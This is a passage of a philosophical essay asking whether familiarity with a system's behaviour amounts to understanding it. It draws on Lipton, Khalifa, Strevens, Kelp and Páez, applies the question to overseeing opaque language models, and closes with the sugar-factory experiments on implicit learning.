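# Does familiarity with a system's behaviour count as understanding it?

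## What it could mean to understand a system

A person who works with a complicated system for long enough usually learns how it behaves. A good baker, for example, may know an oven well but have no idea how its thermostat works. Philosophers disagree about whether such familiarity amounts to understanding. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies and governments rely on people to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose inner workings nobody can fully explain.

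Two people might know the same language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, in different ways. One has used it every day for a year to draft reports and fix code. She knows which requests it handles well, how to reword a question that got a poor answer, and roughly when it will invent a source. The other is a researcher in interpretability, the field that explains AI models, especially by studying their internal workings. He has spent the same year tracing how numbers inside the model change as it processes a sentence, and he seldom types a request of his own. The user can probably only guess why the model invented a source yesterday, while the researcher may need several tries to get a decent contract summary that she would get in one.

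Understanding a model could mean at least four things: being able to operate it, predicting what it will do, knowing why it produced a particular output, or knowing how its parts work together. A person can have one of these without another. A commuter can predict that the old bus will stall on the hill without being able to drive it. A user who always gets a good answer by the third attempt can operate a model without being able to predict its first reply. The user has behavioural familiarity, which is knowledge of what a system does in various conditions, gained by using or watching it. A researcher instead studies the mechanism, which is the internal parts and processes that produce the behaviour.

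### Four kinds of understanding and one car

Philosophers have names for several kinds of understanding, and an ordinary car can illustrate the four that matter most here.

Functional understanding is knowing what a system is for and which inputs go with which outputs, without knowing its mechanism. A driver who knows that pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster has this kind of understanding. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which someone who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock can work out, without thinking about its circuits, that pressing certain buttons will make it ring some hours later. The inference works for clocks with very different mechanisms, as long as they do what their designers intended. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto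 on research into explaining AI, emphasises correlations between inputs and outputs rather than the system's purpose, and suggests that understanding these correlations might be enough for most users in many cases.

Practical understanding is the grasp people show in skilled use, such as when a driver keeps control of a car on an icy bend. It requires more than knowing how to do something. Bengson (2017), in *The Unity of Understanding*, points out that a novice and a master both know how to play the piano, but the novice's grasp soon reaches its limits. Skilled people can cope with unfamiliar situations, which Bengson contrasts with "phrasebook" knowledge of the correct moves. A year of daily use therefore doesn't guarantee practical understanding, since someone who spends it pasting the same twenty prompts into a model gains only phrasebook knowledge.

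Philosophers disagree about what practical understanding consists of, and the disagreement bears on the user's case. Bengson argues that practical understanding is an intellectual grasp of the activity, which guides the skilled person's actions.

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, replies that people often acquire the skill before anyone grasps the method, and cites a four-year study of ecologists who developed skills before making their methods explicit. Stuart instead requires that the person has learned the skill through effort and can control its use. A radiologist's ability to spot a tumour in an x-ray meets this requirement, even if the radiologist cannot explain the method, but ordinary eyesight does not. The user of the language model may well have practical understanding by this standard, though it is less clear whether they have it by Bengson's.

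Understanding why means grasping what makes a particular event or output happen. If a car won't start, its owner understands why if she grasps that the headlights, left on overnight, drained the battery. Being right about the cause may not be enough. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, describes a café customer whose knee knocks a table and spills a cup of coffee. Someone who hears about the knock from a reliable witness knows the cause, but might still be unable to say whether a gentler knock would have spilled the coffee too. Grimm also imagines a shaman in the café who believes that he spilled the coffee by willing it. This explanation fits everything else he believes, and he has an answer about what would have happened had he not willed it. Grimm grants him "subjective understanding" but not the objective kind, which requires a more or less correct picture of the world. Users of language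 models can form equally coherent but false theories about why a certain phrasing works.

Objectual understanding means grasping how the parts of a system depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of mechanics who understand engines, and so can make sense of engines they have never encountered and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Knowing many facts about a system is not enough for this kind of understanding. In Grimm's example, a man knows a lot about the New York subway, including its routes and history, but does not know how the system works.

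Understanding why and objectual understanding may not be fully separate. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, follows Grimm in treating understanding why as a local form of objectual understanding. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth cannot say what an eruption the size of Krakatoa's would do to temperatures, because that requires some grasp of the atmosphere as a whole. Páez concludes that understanding a single decision of an AI model requires some understanding of the model itself. If that is right, the user cannot learn why the model invented a source from her year of experience alone.

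### Knowledge that people can use but not state

The user may be unable to put much of what she knows into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is recognising a face. Almost everyone can pick a friend out of a crowd, but almost no one can say which features they recognised the friend by. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot put into words. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that a person can state to others.

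In the 1940s, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. Many philosophers had assumed that acting intelligently means consulting true statements and applying them. Ryle replied that this leads to an infinite regress. Consulting a statement and applying it to the case at hand is itself something a person can do well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further statement, the person would never act. The article *Tacit Knowing* places this argument among the roots of the modern discussion. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagree with Ryle, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case.

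Ryle's distinction only partly matches Polanyi's, because knowing how is often tacit but need not be. A person can know how to change a tyre and also recite every step.

Whether tacit knowledge can amount to understanding is more contentious than whether it is knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that chicken-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into male and female, seem to know a chick's sex even when they cannot give their reasons, whereas it sounds much stranger to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they cannot explain anything about it. Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding includes the ability to give reasons. Grimm, in later work, allows that understanding can be inarticulate, and the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that expert users of a machine can have causal knowledge they cannot state. The examples may differ because people learn about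 the Civil War mostly through words but learn about machines partly by handling them.

A person's own sense of understanding is poor evidence either way. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how pedalling drives a bicycle forward when they are quite wrong about it, though many of them can presumably ride one.

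### "What if this had been different?"

If neither fluent speech nor a feeling of confidence shows that a person has grasped a cause, we need another test. The most influential proposal comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) that an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different. It therefore lets people answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions, which philosophers call counterfactual because they concern situations that did not occur. In this sense, causal knowledge means knowing what would change in a system if something else were changed.

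Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give a simple case. Suppose that the height of a particular plant follows the formula

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertiliser, a₁ and a₂ fixed numbers, and U the error from unknown sources. Now suppose that changing the water by ΔX₁ and the fertiliser by ΔX₂ really would change the height by about a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂. Then the formula explains something about the plant, although it is no law of nature and contains nothing about roots or cells.

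The formula does not explain much, though. If a gardener pours a whole season's water on the plant on the last day, the plant will not grow tall, whatever the formula predicts. A theory of plant physiology would presumably still hold in that case, and Hitchcock and Woodward count an explanation as deeper when its generalisation holds under a wider range of changes. These changes must affect the outcome only through the factor in question. Watering with a high-pressure hose, for example, is a bad test of what water does because the hose also batters the stem.

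A user of a language model can test it by changing one phrase in a request, sending both versions many times and comparing the replies. If the replies differ consistently, she has gained some causal knowledge, though it is shallow. If she only notices patterns, she is more likely to get the cause wrong. She may find that her long requests get better answers and credit their length, when she writes long requests only about subjects she knows well and that knowledge may explain the better answers.

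Páez is stricter. He holds that people who tinker with a model's inputs form only generalisations with "a very weak inductive base", and that true counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. But earlier in the same paper he says that adjusting a lever and watching the effects is a way of beginning to understand a system. It is hard to see why adjusting a prompt would not count as well. A more modest version of his point seems safer, namely that tests on inputs support conclusions about similar inputs, but the tests alone do not establish how similar those inputs must be.

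The economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the same worry with a car. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), he imagines a series of speed tests on a flat, dry road, which yield a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. Knowing this relation might be enough to drive at a prescribed speed. But the driver would still know nothing about the mechanism, and the relation may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo says that such a relation has far less "autonomy" than the laws of friction and thermodynamics, because it depends on many other relations holding at the same time.

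He adds, in the familiar user's favour, that how long a relation lasts in practice depends on which changes actually happen. If the road stays flat and nobody alters the engine, a driver can rely on the pedal rule for years.

### Why language models make the question pressing

A user who lacks objectual understanding of a machine can usually rely on people who have it. The driver does not know how the gearbox works, but the engineers who designed it do. Language models are different because nobody designs them part by part. Engineers choose the overall layout and the training procedure. The procedure has the model guess each next word in an enormous amount of text, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers to bring the guesses closer to the words that actually follow. Further training shapes how the model answers requests. No engineer picks the individual numbers or decides what each should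 do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, contrast modern AI with older software in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have said exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing a number would do. Yudkowsky and Soares put interpretability research, as of early 2025, at less than a thousandth of that level of understanding. They say they did not calculate the figure, and they are arguing for a position, so it is best read as a strong opinion. The underlying contrast is not much disputed, and they also cite Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who in 2024 endorsed the statement that people do not understand how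 neural networks (which include language models) work.

This opacity remains even for the company that made the model, which can read every number in it, more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. The numbers are usually the wrong level of detail for explaining how the model works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to explaining a differential, the part of a car that lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds in a bend. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would be no use even if it were true. A complete list of a model's numbers is likewise accurate but, for most purposes, explains little, though researchers can sometimes trace a particular wrong answer to something inside the model. The model's makers can also test its behaviour on as many questions as they like. They can therefore end up in something like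 the user's position, with far more data, knowing a great deal about what the model does and much less about how it does it.

This question matters when someone with experience of a model is asked to vouch for it. Suppose a hospital wants the model to draft letters to patients and asks the user whether that is safe. Her answer has to cover letters she has never seen, and the people relying on it cannot check it against her experience. If behavioural familiarity is a form of understanding, her year of use is a qualification, and the hospital has reason to take her unease seriously even when she cannot explain it. If it is not, she can report what the model has done so far, but somebody else has to judge whether that record is a good guide to the new letters. The researcher is not an obvious replacement, since he may know a few parts of the mechanism well and have no idea how the model writes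 to a frightened patient. If vouching for a model requires objectual understanding of the whole model, there may currently be nobody the hospital could ask.

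## Peter Lipton's expert machine user

Philosophers of science used to regard familiarity as irrelevant to understanding. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, whose theory of explanation dominated the field until the 1970s, distinguished a feeling of "empathic familiarity" from real understanding, which they thought comes from showing that an event is a case of a general regularity. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) recount in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* that many philosophers in this tradition concluded that understanding was only a psychological by-product of science.

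In his essay *Understanding without Explanation*, published posthumously in 2009, the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that long use of a machine can teach a person what causes what, and that this knowledge is a form of understanding even if she cannot state it. His argument does not rely on the feeling of familiarity. De Regt and colleagues quote him as saying that "understanding is a form of knowledge; the feeling of understanding is not".

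Lipton was arguing against the common view that to understand something is to have an explanation of it. Skilled people plausibly have a practical kind of understanding, but he set that aside and considered only understanding why something happens, so that he could argue on his opponents' terms. His argument therefore credits the operator with understanding because of what she has learned about causes by working the machine, not because she can work it.

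### The argument and the orrery

Lipton's argument has four premises:

1. To understand why something happens is to have the knowledge that a correct explanation of it would provide.
2. Correct explanations often provide knowledge of causes.
3. People can learn the causes of a machine's behaviour by becoming expert at using it, and may be unable to put that knowledge into words.
4. An explanation has to be explicit.

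It follows that:

5. People can understand why a machine behaves as it does without having an explanation.

The argument depends on separating an explanation from the knowledge it gives. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, compares this to heating, since burning wood provides heat but so do other things. Lipton listed four kinds of knowledge that explanations provide: knowledge of causes, of necessity (that something had to be so), of possibility (that it could have been so) and of unification (that seemingly different things belong together). Elgin (2010), in a review of *Scientific Understanding*, the volume that contains Lipton's essay, illustrates unification with gravity. People understand gravity to some extent once they see that an apple falling from a tree and the moon circling the earth are fundamentally the same kind of event. Lipton thought people could get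 all four kinds of knowledge without an explanation, though the machine user needs only knowledge of causes.

Lipton describes a scientist who becomes expert at using a complicated machine and so acquires causal information that she "may be in no position to articulate". For example, a technician might have run the same electron microscope for ten years. When the image starts to drift, she sometimes turns the beam down and sometimes waits. An engineer might say that she turns it down when electric charge is building up on the sample, and waits when the stage is still warming. She cannot say how she tells the two apart, but she nearly always picks the right remedy. If she is really responding to the causes of the drift, on Lipton's view she understands why the image is drifting.

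His other example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system in which the planets move round the sun. Seen from the earth, Mars usually moves eastward against the stars, but every two years or so it appears to go backward for some weeks, because the earth, on a smaller and faster orbit, overtakes it. Someone who plays with an orrery may see how the backward motion happens and still be unable to explain it without the model in front of her. Lipton insisted that such a person's understanding is real.

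The orrery is the easier case to accept, I think most readers would agree, because it puts the relevant arrangement on display.

 

A person watching the orrery sees the earth overtake Mars. The technician sees only the microscope's controls and the image, and may have used it for ten years without seeing what happens between them. The orrery therefore supports the claim that people can grasp a mechanism without words. The microscope example has to support the bolder claim that people can learn causes without seeing the mechanism at all.

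Lipton wrote that his approach "lets explanations set the standard for what kind of knowledge counts as understanding", so not all causal information qualifies. The technician may know that the hum of the vacuum pump gives her a headache, but no explanation of the drifting image would include this causal information, so it does not add to her understanding of the drift. People can also have a skill without the relevant knowledge. Khalifa points out that many people can ride a bicycle but far fewer understand the physics that makes riding possible.

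The same limit applies to a person who learns that a certain phrase makes a language model refuse a request. She knows a cause of the refusal, which an explanation would probably mention, but she does not know why the phrase has that effect. An explanation of that would have to mention things she has never observed.

### Khalifa's ideal

In a 2013 reply to Lipton, Kareem Khalifa accepts that the machine user understands something but denies that this makes explanation any less important. In his view, explanation is the ideal of understanding, and we should judge every other way of understanding by how closely it matches what a good and correct explanation would give us. He compares this ideal to a morally ideal person, who is good by definition, whereas the rest of us are good only if we live up to the standard. Likewise, knowing a correct explanation always brings understanding, while handling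 a machine may or may not.

Khalifa adds a stronger claim, which he calls the Superior Explanation Thesis. Let U(w) be everything a person understands about an event by some route w that involves no explanation, and let U(e) be everything she would understand by knowing an explanation e. The thesis is that for every such w there is a correct and reasonably good e for which

U(w) ⊂ U(e)

where the symbol means that U(e) contains all of U(w) and something more. By "reasonably good" he means an explanation that a disinterested reader would find neither dreadful nor superhumanly demanding.

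The thesis fits another of Lipton's examples well. Someone has rigged a boxing match so that Baker, the better boxer, will take a dive in the tenth round. In the fifth, Able knocks him out with a lucky uppercut. A spectator who knows about the fix but missed the punch has some understanding of why Able won, since she knows he would have won anyway. A spectator who knows about both the fix and the punch plainly understands the result better.

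Galileo's argument about falling bodies gives a similar result. If heavier things fell faster, a light weight tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy weight alone. But the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. It cannot do both, so the speed of falling cannot depend on weight in this way. Lipton thought that the argument lets us understand that this must be so without explaining it. Khalifa answers that Galileo has only ruled out a wrong explanation, and that someone who also knew what determines a body's acceleration would understand more.

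In both examples, the explanation adds a fact about the boxers or the falling weights. The machine user is a harder case for Khalifa, because by assumption she already knows the causes and lacks only the words to describe them.

### Dan, Emily and Fred

Khalifa simplifies the case to a device that oscillates when Dan flips a switch. Dan knows that flipping the switch starts and stops the device, but he may have no words for "switch" or "oscillator". Emily knows everything Dan knows, and she can also say in English that flipping the switch causes the object to oscillate. Khalifa asks whether knowing an explanation requires being able to put it into words.

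If it does, Emily has an explanation that Dan lacks, and Khalifa argues that she understands more. She knows that a certain English sentence refers to a certain causal fact, which Khalifa calls semantic knowledge. He answers the worry that experts know things that are hard to put into words by saying that his thesis needs only one explanation that captures them. Emily can give a kind of lecture-demonstration, doing whatever Dan does and commenting on it as she goes. For any other case, he says, "we simply imagine tacit knowers with the ability to say what they know".

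Now suppose that an explanation needs no spoken or written words. Khalifa introduces Fred, who is mute and has the same causal knowledge. When Fred expresses it in sign language, he is clearly explaining, and Khalifa sees no principled reason why Dan cannot explain with his hands too. Dan might flip the switch to show other people what it does, and if they see what he means, he has improvised a small sign language. Dan would then have an explanation, so he would not be an example of understanding without one. Anyone who insists that Fred can express more than Dan has to accept that Fred, like Emily, has semantic knowledge that Dan lacks.

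Emily's advantage doesn't seem to be an understanding of the device. Suppose she learns to say the same thing in Finnish. She now knows that a second sentence refers to the same causal fact, so by Khalifa's measure she understands the oscillator better, but it seems more natural to say that she has only learned some Finnish.

Khalifa offers two examples to show that semantic knowledge can deepen understanding. Scientists have often had to work out what a technical language refers to in the physical world before they could make progress. And students who complain that a poor essay hides their deep understanding are often wrong. Neither example fits Dan very well. Learning what a symbol in an equation stands for can let a physicist use information that was already in the equation, but Dan has no unused information that learning the words would let him use. The student's essay is probably poor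 because she has not worked out how the ideas fit together, whereas Khalifa stipulates that Dan knows the same causes as Emily.

Words do help in other ways. De Regt and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Petri Ylikoski that putting intuitions into an external form lets other people discuss and test them. If Dan is wrong, and the device really responds to the lid he always closes before he flips the switch, someone who hears Emily's sentence can object to it. This makes Emily more likely to understand the device next year and more useful to anyone who has to rely on her, but it does not show that she understands it better today.

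Fred's case shows less than it first appears to, because he can state what he knows in sign language, which is a full language. His knowledge is therefore explicit. Dan's performance is closer to what someone with tacit knowledge could do, but it succeeds because the device has only one switch. If the microscope technician adjusted three dials while a trainee watched, the trainee could not tell which adjustment mattered, or what the technician would have done if the image had drifted for another reason. One performance shows what an expert does in one situation, but much of her causal knowledge concerns other situations.

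It also becomes harder to imagine an Emily for every expert as the machine gets more complicated. Khalifa's argument requires only that a knowable explanation exist, which may well be true of the microscope. The technician may still be unable to give that explanation, and it may be that nobody has worked it out yet.

His later theory offers a better way to compare users. According to Höhl in *Scientific Understanding*, it holds that one person understands why something happens better than another if she grasps more of the correct explanations and the relations between them, or if her grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. Getting closer involves considering plausible rival explanations and comparing them in the light of evidence. By this standard, the technician could improve her understanding by checking whether a warm stage really makes the image drift on cold mornings. She would learn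 something about the microscope that she could not learn from new vocabulary alone.

### Grasping without words, and understanding by degrees

Michael Strevens rejects the conclusion that Khalifa was willing to grant. In *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), he holds that a person has scientific understanding of something if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a set of propositions with a certain structure, and grasping it means directly apprehending that the propositions are true and fit together in the right way.

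Someone can know all the right statements and still fail this test. Strevens imagines a person who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how. She could recite the explanation, but she does not understand Kepler's laws.

If reciting an explanation is not enough to grasp it, Strevens sees no reason to think it is necessary either. He argues that the person playing with the orrery grasps an explanation but cannot articulate it. Someone else might be able to, and she is just "the wrong person for the job" of communicating it. Strevens therefore denies Lipton's premise that explanations have to be explicit, and Lipton's argument fails without it.

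Much of this disagreement is about the word "explanation". Lipton and Strevens agree that a person can understand something she cannot explain. Lipton says she has no explanation, while Strevens says she has one but cannot express it. Which of them is right makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust the technician.

Strevens's version requires that what the expert grasps be correct. His example is people who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may grasp every part of their story and feel that they understand the canyon, but they do not. His version gives no way to tell whether an expert who cannot put what she knows into words has grasped an explanation or merely formed a good habit. Strevens says he has no account of grasping, and calls the question of its nature perhaps the deepest in all philosophy.

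Christoph Kelp (2015) draws a different lesson from the examples than Lipton does. In *Understanding Phenomena*, he argues that they show philosophers have badly overintellectualised understanding. They began by asking what it takes to understand something at all, and required too much. Kelp instead starts with the best possible understanding of something, which a person has if she knows everything about it and her knowledge is fully connected. Everyone else understands it to the degree that they come close to this.

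The connections matter because a person can know a lot and understand very little. Kelp imagines someone who hears four facts about a piece of litmus paper from four sources in four languages. The facts are that a sample turned the paper red, that only acids do this, that the sample was an acid, and that the paper turned red because of it. Until he puts these facts together, he has little or no understanding of what happened.

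Kelp also objects to Khalifa's ideal with the example of a student who learns the correct explanation of how bodies accelerate. Later she hears Aristotle's rival explanation, that heavier bodies fall faster, and cannot tell which to believe. Then she learns Galileo's argument and can dismiss Aristotle's explanation. She seems to understand acceleration better than she did at the start, although her explanation of it is the same. If so, knowledge that isn't part of an explanation can improve understanding. A machine user might then add something even to what the engineers can explain.

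Kelp thinks that whether we may simply say someone understands something depends on the context. The statement is true if the person knows enough to perform whatever task is at issue. Kelp cites a similar point by Daniel Wilkenfeld, that primary school teachers discussing exam results may say a child understands the geography of Scotland, but a committee hiring a geography professor would have to deny it. Likewise, the technician may understand the microscope well enough to take good pictures with it but not well enough to redesign it.

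Kelp's view seems the most helpful of these on familiarity, because it allows that experience counts but may not be enough. However, it requires someone to specify the task. Drafting routine letters with a model is a fairly specific task, but noticing if the model ever does something dangerous is not, and it is hard to say in advance how much a person would need to know to do it. The litmus example also suggests that a user who has collected hundreds of separate tricks for getting good answers may be far from understanding the model, even if every trick works.

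### From machines to AI models

Andrés Páez applies Lipton's argument to AI because he thinks traditional explanations are unavailable for opaque models. A true explanation of a decision would have to trace the causes through millions of interdependent values, and in 2019 he considered this impossible in principle. If understanding required such an explanation, nobody could understand these models, so Páez looks for other routes. He cites Lipton on tacit causal knowledge and calls direct manipulation, or tinkering, an even more obvious source of it than images and physical models. He also says that the ability to bring a system into new desired states should count as a sign of understanding.

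Later in the same paper he is much less generous. He says that tinkering with inputs supports only weak generalisations and is not genuine counterfactual reasoning, and that settling for knowing which inputs go with which outputs means trusting the model like an oracle.

He could not quite reconcile the two passages by saying that tinkering is where understanding begins and that overseers need more, because a user who can reliably steer a model into new states already shows what he called a sign of understanding. His complaint about weak generalisations is a good reason to doubt how far her causal knowledge extends, but not to deny that she has any.

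Páez also worries about distribution shift, a change in conditions that makes new cases unlike those a system or its user has met. A model may have learned patterns that held in past data but will not hold in future data, and its record of accuracy would not reveal this. He concludes that confidence in a model requires some grasp of how it works. The user's experience may likewise mislead her when she moves from business reports to letters for patients, or when the company replaces the model with a new version under the same name.

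Knowing the mechanism would help here if it showed which changes matter. An engineer who knows that an engine's coolant freezes at a certain temperature can foresee a failure that someone who has driven only in summer has never experienced. Partial knowledge of the mechanism, like the interpretability researcher's, might not help.

Páez's own remedy is open to a version of his objection. He recommends interpretative models, which are simpler models, such as decision trees, that approximate how the opaque one behaves. Researchers often fit these to the opaque model's outputs. A decision tree made this way is also a generalisation from observed behaviour, and it too can fail on new cases. Anyone can read the tree, and Páez rightly insists that its makers should be completely open about its limits. Being explicit gives it an advantage over the user's tacit knowledge, which comes with no statement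 of its limits, but the tree need not capture any more of the mechanism than she does.

He also argues that knowledge of inputs and outputs hinders accountability. If a model makes a harmful and unexpected decision, its past accuracy does not establish who is to blame, and somebody has to find out why it made that decision. This is a fair point about what an investigation needs, even if the user understands the model very well for other purposes. But Páez allows that people can happily accept book and film recommendations from a system they do not understand, because finding out how it works would not be worth the effort. This is close to Kelp's view that how much a person has to know depends on the task.

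Michael Stuart takes up the skill that Lipton set aside. On Stuart's account, a person has practical understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve her goals, and deserves credit for gaining those skills. She understands the range of things she can do with the system, as a pianist understands the possibilities of a piano. Scientists who become skilled at using an AI tool understand the tool in this sense, and may also gain some practical understanding of whatever they use it to study. Stuart says this even of laboratories that use AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

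This account answers part of the worry about distribution shift, because Stuart counts a skill as better developed the more robust it is to changes in the environment. A user who can handle only familiar requests is therefore less skilled than one who can also handle unfamiliar ones.

But someone can have practical understanding and still be seriously wrong about causes. Stuart allows that the chemists who skilfully controlled and measured combustion had practical understanding, even if they described what they were doing in terms of phlogiston, which does not exist. If so, a user can have practical understanding of a language model without knowing why it does what it does. Lipton made the stronger claim that skilled use can provide understanding of why things happen.

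Other philosophers tie understanding even more closely to behaviour. Stuart names Adrian Currie and Johannes Lenhard among those who identify practical understanding with abilities, such as prediction and control. In Lenhard's example, scientists who work with a computer simulation may be unable to follow everything it computes, but in time they develop what he calls "an acquaintance with how the model functions".

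Elgin regards this as a sort of tacit knowledge and is unsure whether to call it understanding. She suggests that if we refuse to, we may struggle to explain why the simulations yield good predictions. Yet a simulation might predict the weather well because its builders got the physics right, regardless of what its users have grasped. One could test what the users have grasped by asking them to predict what the simulation will do before they run it.

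### What only evidence can settle

Lipton said that a scientist *may* gain causal knowledge by becoming an expert user of a machine. That possibility was enough for his argument, because a single possible case refutes the claim that understanding always requires an explanation. But a hospital that wants to rely on a particular user needs to know whether she has actually gained such knowledge, and it can't learn this from an argument about the meaning of "explanation".

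The microscope technician could perform well without it. She might remember what to do in several hundred situations but not know what connects them. Or she might depend on a clue that happens to accompany the cause. If the stage is usually still warming when the room is cold, she could learn to wait on cold mornings. She would look like an expert, but her rule would stop working once someone repaired the heating.

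Tests can separate these possibilities without requiring her to explain anything. An examiner could change one setting and ask her to point to the image she expects, warm the room while leaving the stage cold, or ask for a kind of picture she has never had to produce. Correct predictions about changes she has never seen would be good evidence that she knows some causes. Making the tests less and less like her usual work would show roughly where her knowledge ends, and asking how sure she is each time would show whether she recognises that limit.

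We have some reason to expect different results in different jobs. Höhl reports de Regt's view that people can develop reliable intuitions if their environment is stable enough and they can learn its regularities through practice. The technician has had the same microscope for ten years and sees within minutes whether a remedy has worked. The user of a language model may find that the model has changed since last month, and she may never learn that it invented a source if she doesn't check.

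## A simulated sugar factory that people learn to run but cannot explain

It is hard to tell what a skilled microscope user has learned, because so many things can affect the image. Psychologists have instead invented simple systems whose rules they know completely, let people practise on them, and then tested what those people knew. The best known of these systems is a simulated sugar factory.

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling simulated systems of this kind but no better at answering questions about them. Telling people how a system worked helped them answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control of it. The people who practised seem similar to Lipton's expert machine user, who learns causes by using a machine but cannot state them.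 The comparison holds only if practice taught them causes, and psychologists have argued ever since about what they learned.

### The factory's hidden rule

The participant plays the factory's manager. On every turn the screen shows how much sugar the factory has just made, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons, and the manager decides how many workers to employ next, from 100 to 1,200. The goal is to keep output at 9,000 tons. Nobody tells the manager how workers and sugar are related. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule as

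Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

where Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, Wₜ the workforce in hundreds and Pₜ₋₁ the previous output. Results below 1 become 1, and results above 12 become 12. On about two turns in three, the computer also moves the output up or down by one.

Rearranging the rule gives the workforce needed to reach any target T:

W = (T + Pₜ₋₁) / 2

If the last output was 5 and the target is 9, the manager needs (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, or 700 workers. The factory should then make 14 − 5 = 9, plus or minus the random variation.

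The minus sign makes the factory hard to run by common sense. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers. Without the random movements, output would jump to 12,000 tons. If she then kept the same 900 workers, it would drop back to 6,000, and it would keep alternating between the two figures until she changed the number of workers.

Berry and Broadbent counted any output from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target. Even a manager who knew the rule would sometimes miss. After an output that is an odd number of thousands, she can aim for 9,000 tons and is sure to land within range. After an even number, she has to aim for 8,000 or 10,000 tons, and succeeds two times in three. Over a long run, odd and even outputs are equally common, so she would be on target in about 25 turns out of 30.

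The people in these experiments fell far short of that. When Buchner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 38 students in Bonn, the typical student was on target in about 8 of the first 30 turns and 9 of the next 30, an improvement small enough to be chance. The best student managed 19. The participants in the original experiment did somewhat better and improved more, but the skill they supposedly could not explain was still modest.

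### What practice and instruction each left out

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes Berry and Broadbent's experiments with their other task, in which the participant tries to make a simulated person friendly. The person's attitude on each turn depends on the participant's latest behaviour and the person's own previous attitude. Participants were on target more often in their second 30 turns than in their first, but people questioned after 60 turns scored no higher than people questioned after 30.

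In the instruction experiment, one group received a detailed description of the rule between two sets of turns, while another group carried on without it. The instructed group did better on the questions at the end, but spent no more turns on target. One possible reason is that the rule gives the result of a known action. A manager has to work backward from the result she wants to the action that will produce it, and she may not see how to do that during the game.

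The questions tested whether participants could predict the factory's output. In a typical one, the factory had 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons, and participants had to say what the output would be if the next workforce were 900. (The answer is 12,000 tons.) This is one of Woodward's "what if" questions, and a person could answer it by feel, without any words for the rule. On the face of it, then, people who could run the factory but got such questions wrong lacked some of the causal knowledge itself, not just the words for it.

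### Remembering what worked

People who improve at running the factory without learning what would happen in such cases might simply remember what worked. The table gives the right workforce for several outputs and two targets. Where it gives two numbers, no workforce hits the target exactly, but both come within 1,000 tons of it.

| Last output (tons) | Workers for a target of 9,000 tons | Workers for a target of 4,000 tons |
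|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 700 | 400 or 500 |
| 6,000 | 700 or 800 | 500 |
| 7,000 | 800 | 500 or 600 |
| 8,000 | 800 or 900 | 600 |

A manager who had memorised the complete middle column could keep the factory at 9,000 tons as well as someone who knew the rule. But suppose the owner wants 4,000 tons instead. When output is 6,000, she would hire the 700 or 800 workers she has memorised, which would produce 8,000 or 10,000 tons. Every number she has memorised is at least 200 workers too high for the new target. Someone who knows the rule works out (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 and hires 500.

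Her memory could still be useful if it included her mistakes. If she once hired 500 workers at an output of 6,000 tons and got only 4,000 when she wanted more, she can now do the same thing when 4,000 is her target. So the range of situations she remembers matters, and so does whether she remembers their outcomes or only the moves that succeeded.

Dienes and Fahey, in *The role of specific instances in controlling a dynamic system*, took up the idea that people rely on this kind of memory. The Bonn results give it some support. Students correctly answered 56% of the questions about situations they had met while running the factory, and 39% of the questions about new situations. Blind guessing would get about 25%, because there were twelve possible answers and Buchner and colleagues accepted any answer within one step of the right one. The students evidently remembered some situations, but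 they also seem to have known something that applied to new ones, even if it was only that more workers usually means more sugar.

A second experiment in Bonn tested a change similar to the one from 9,000 to 4,000 tons. Eighty-one students ran the factory for three blocks of 20 turns. Some kept the same target throughout, while others had a new one in each block. If people learned only which moves suited one target, they should have had to start learning again with each new target.

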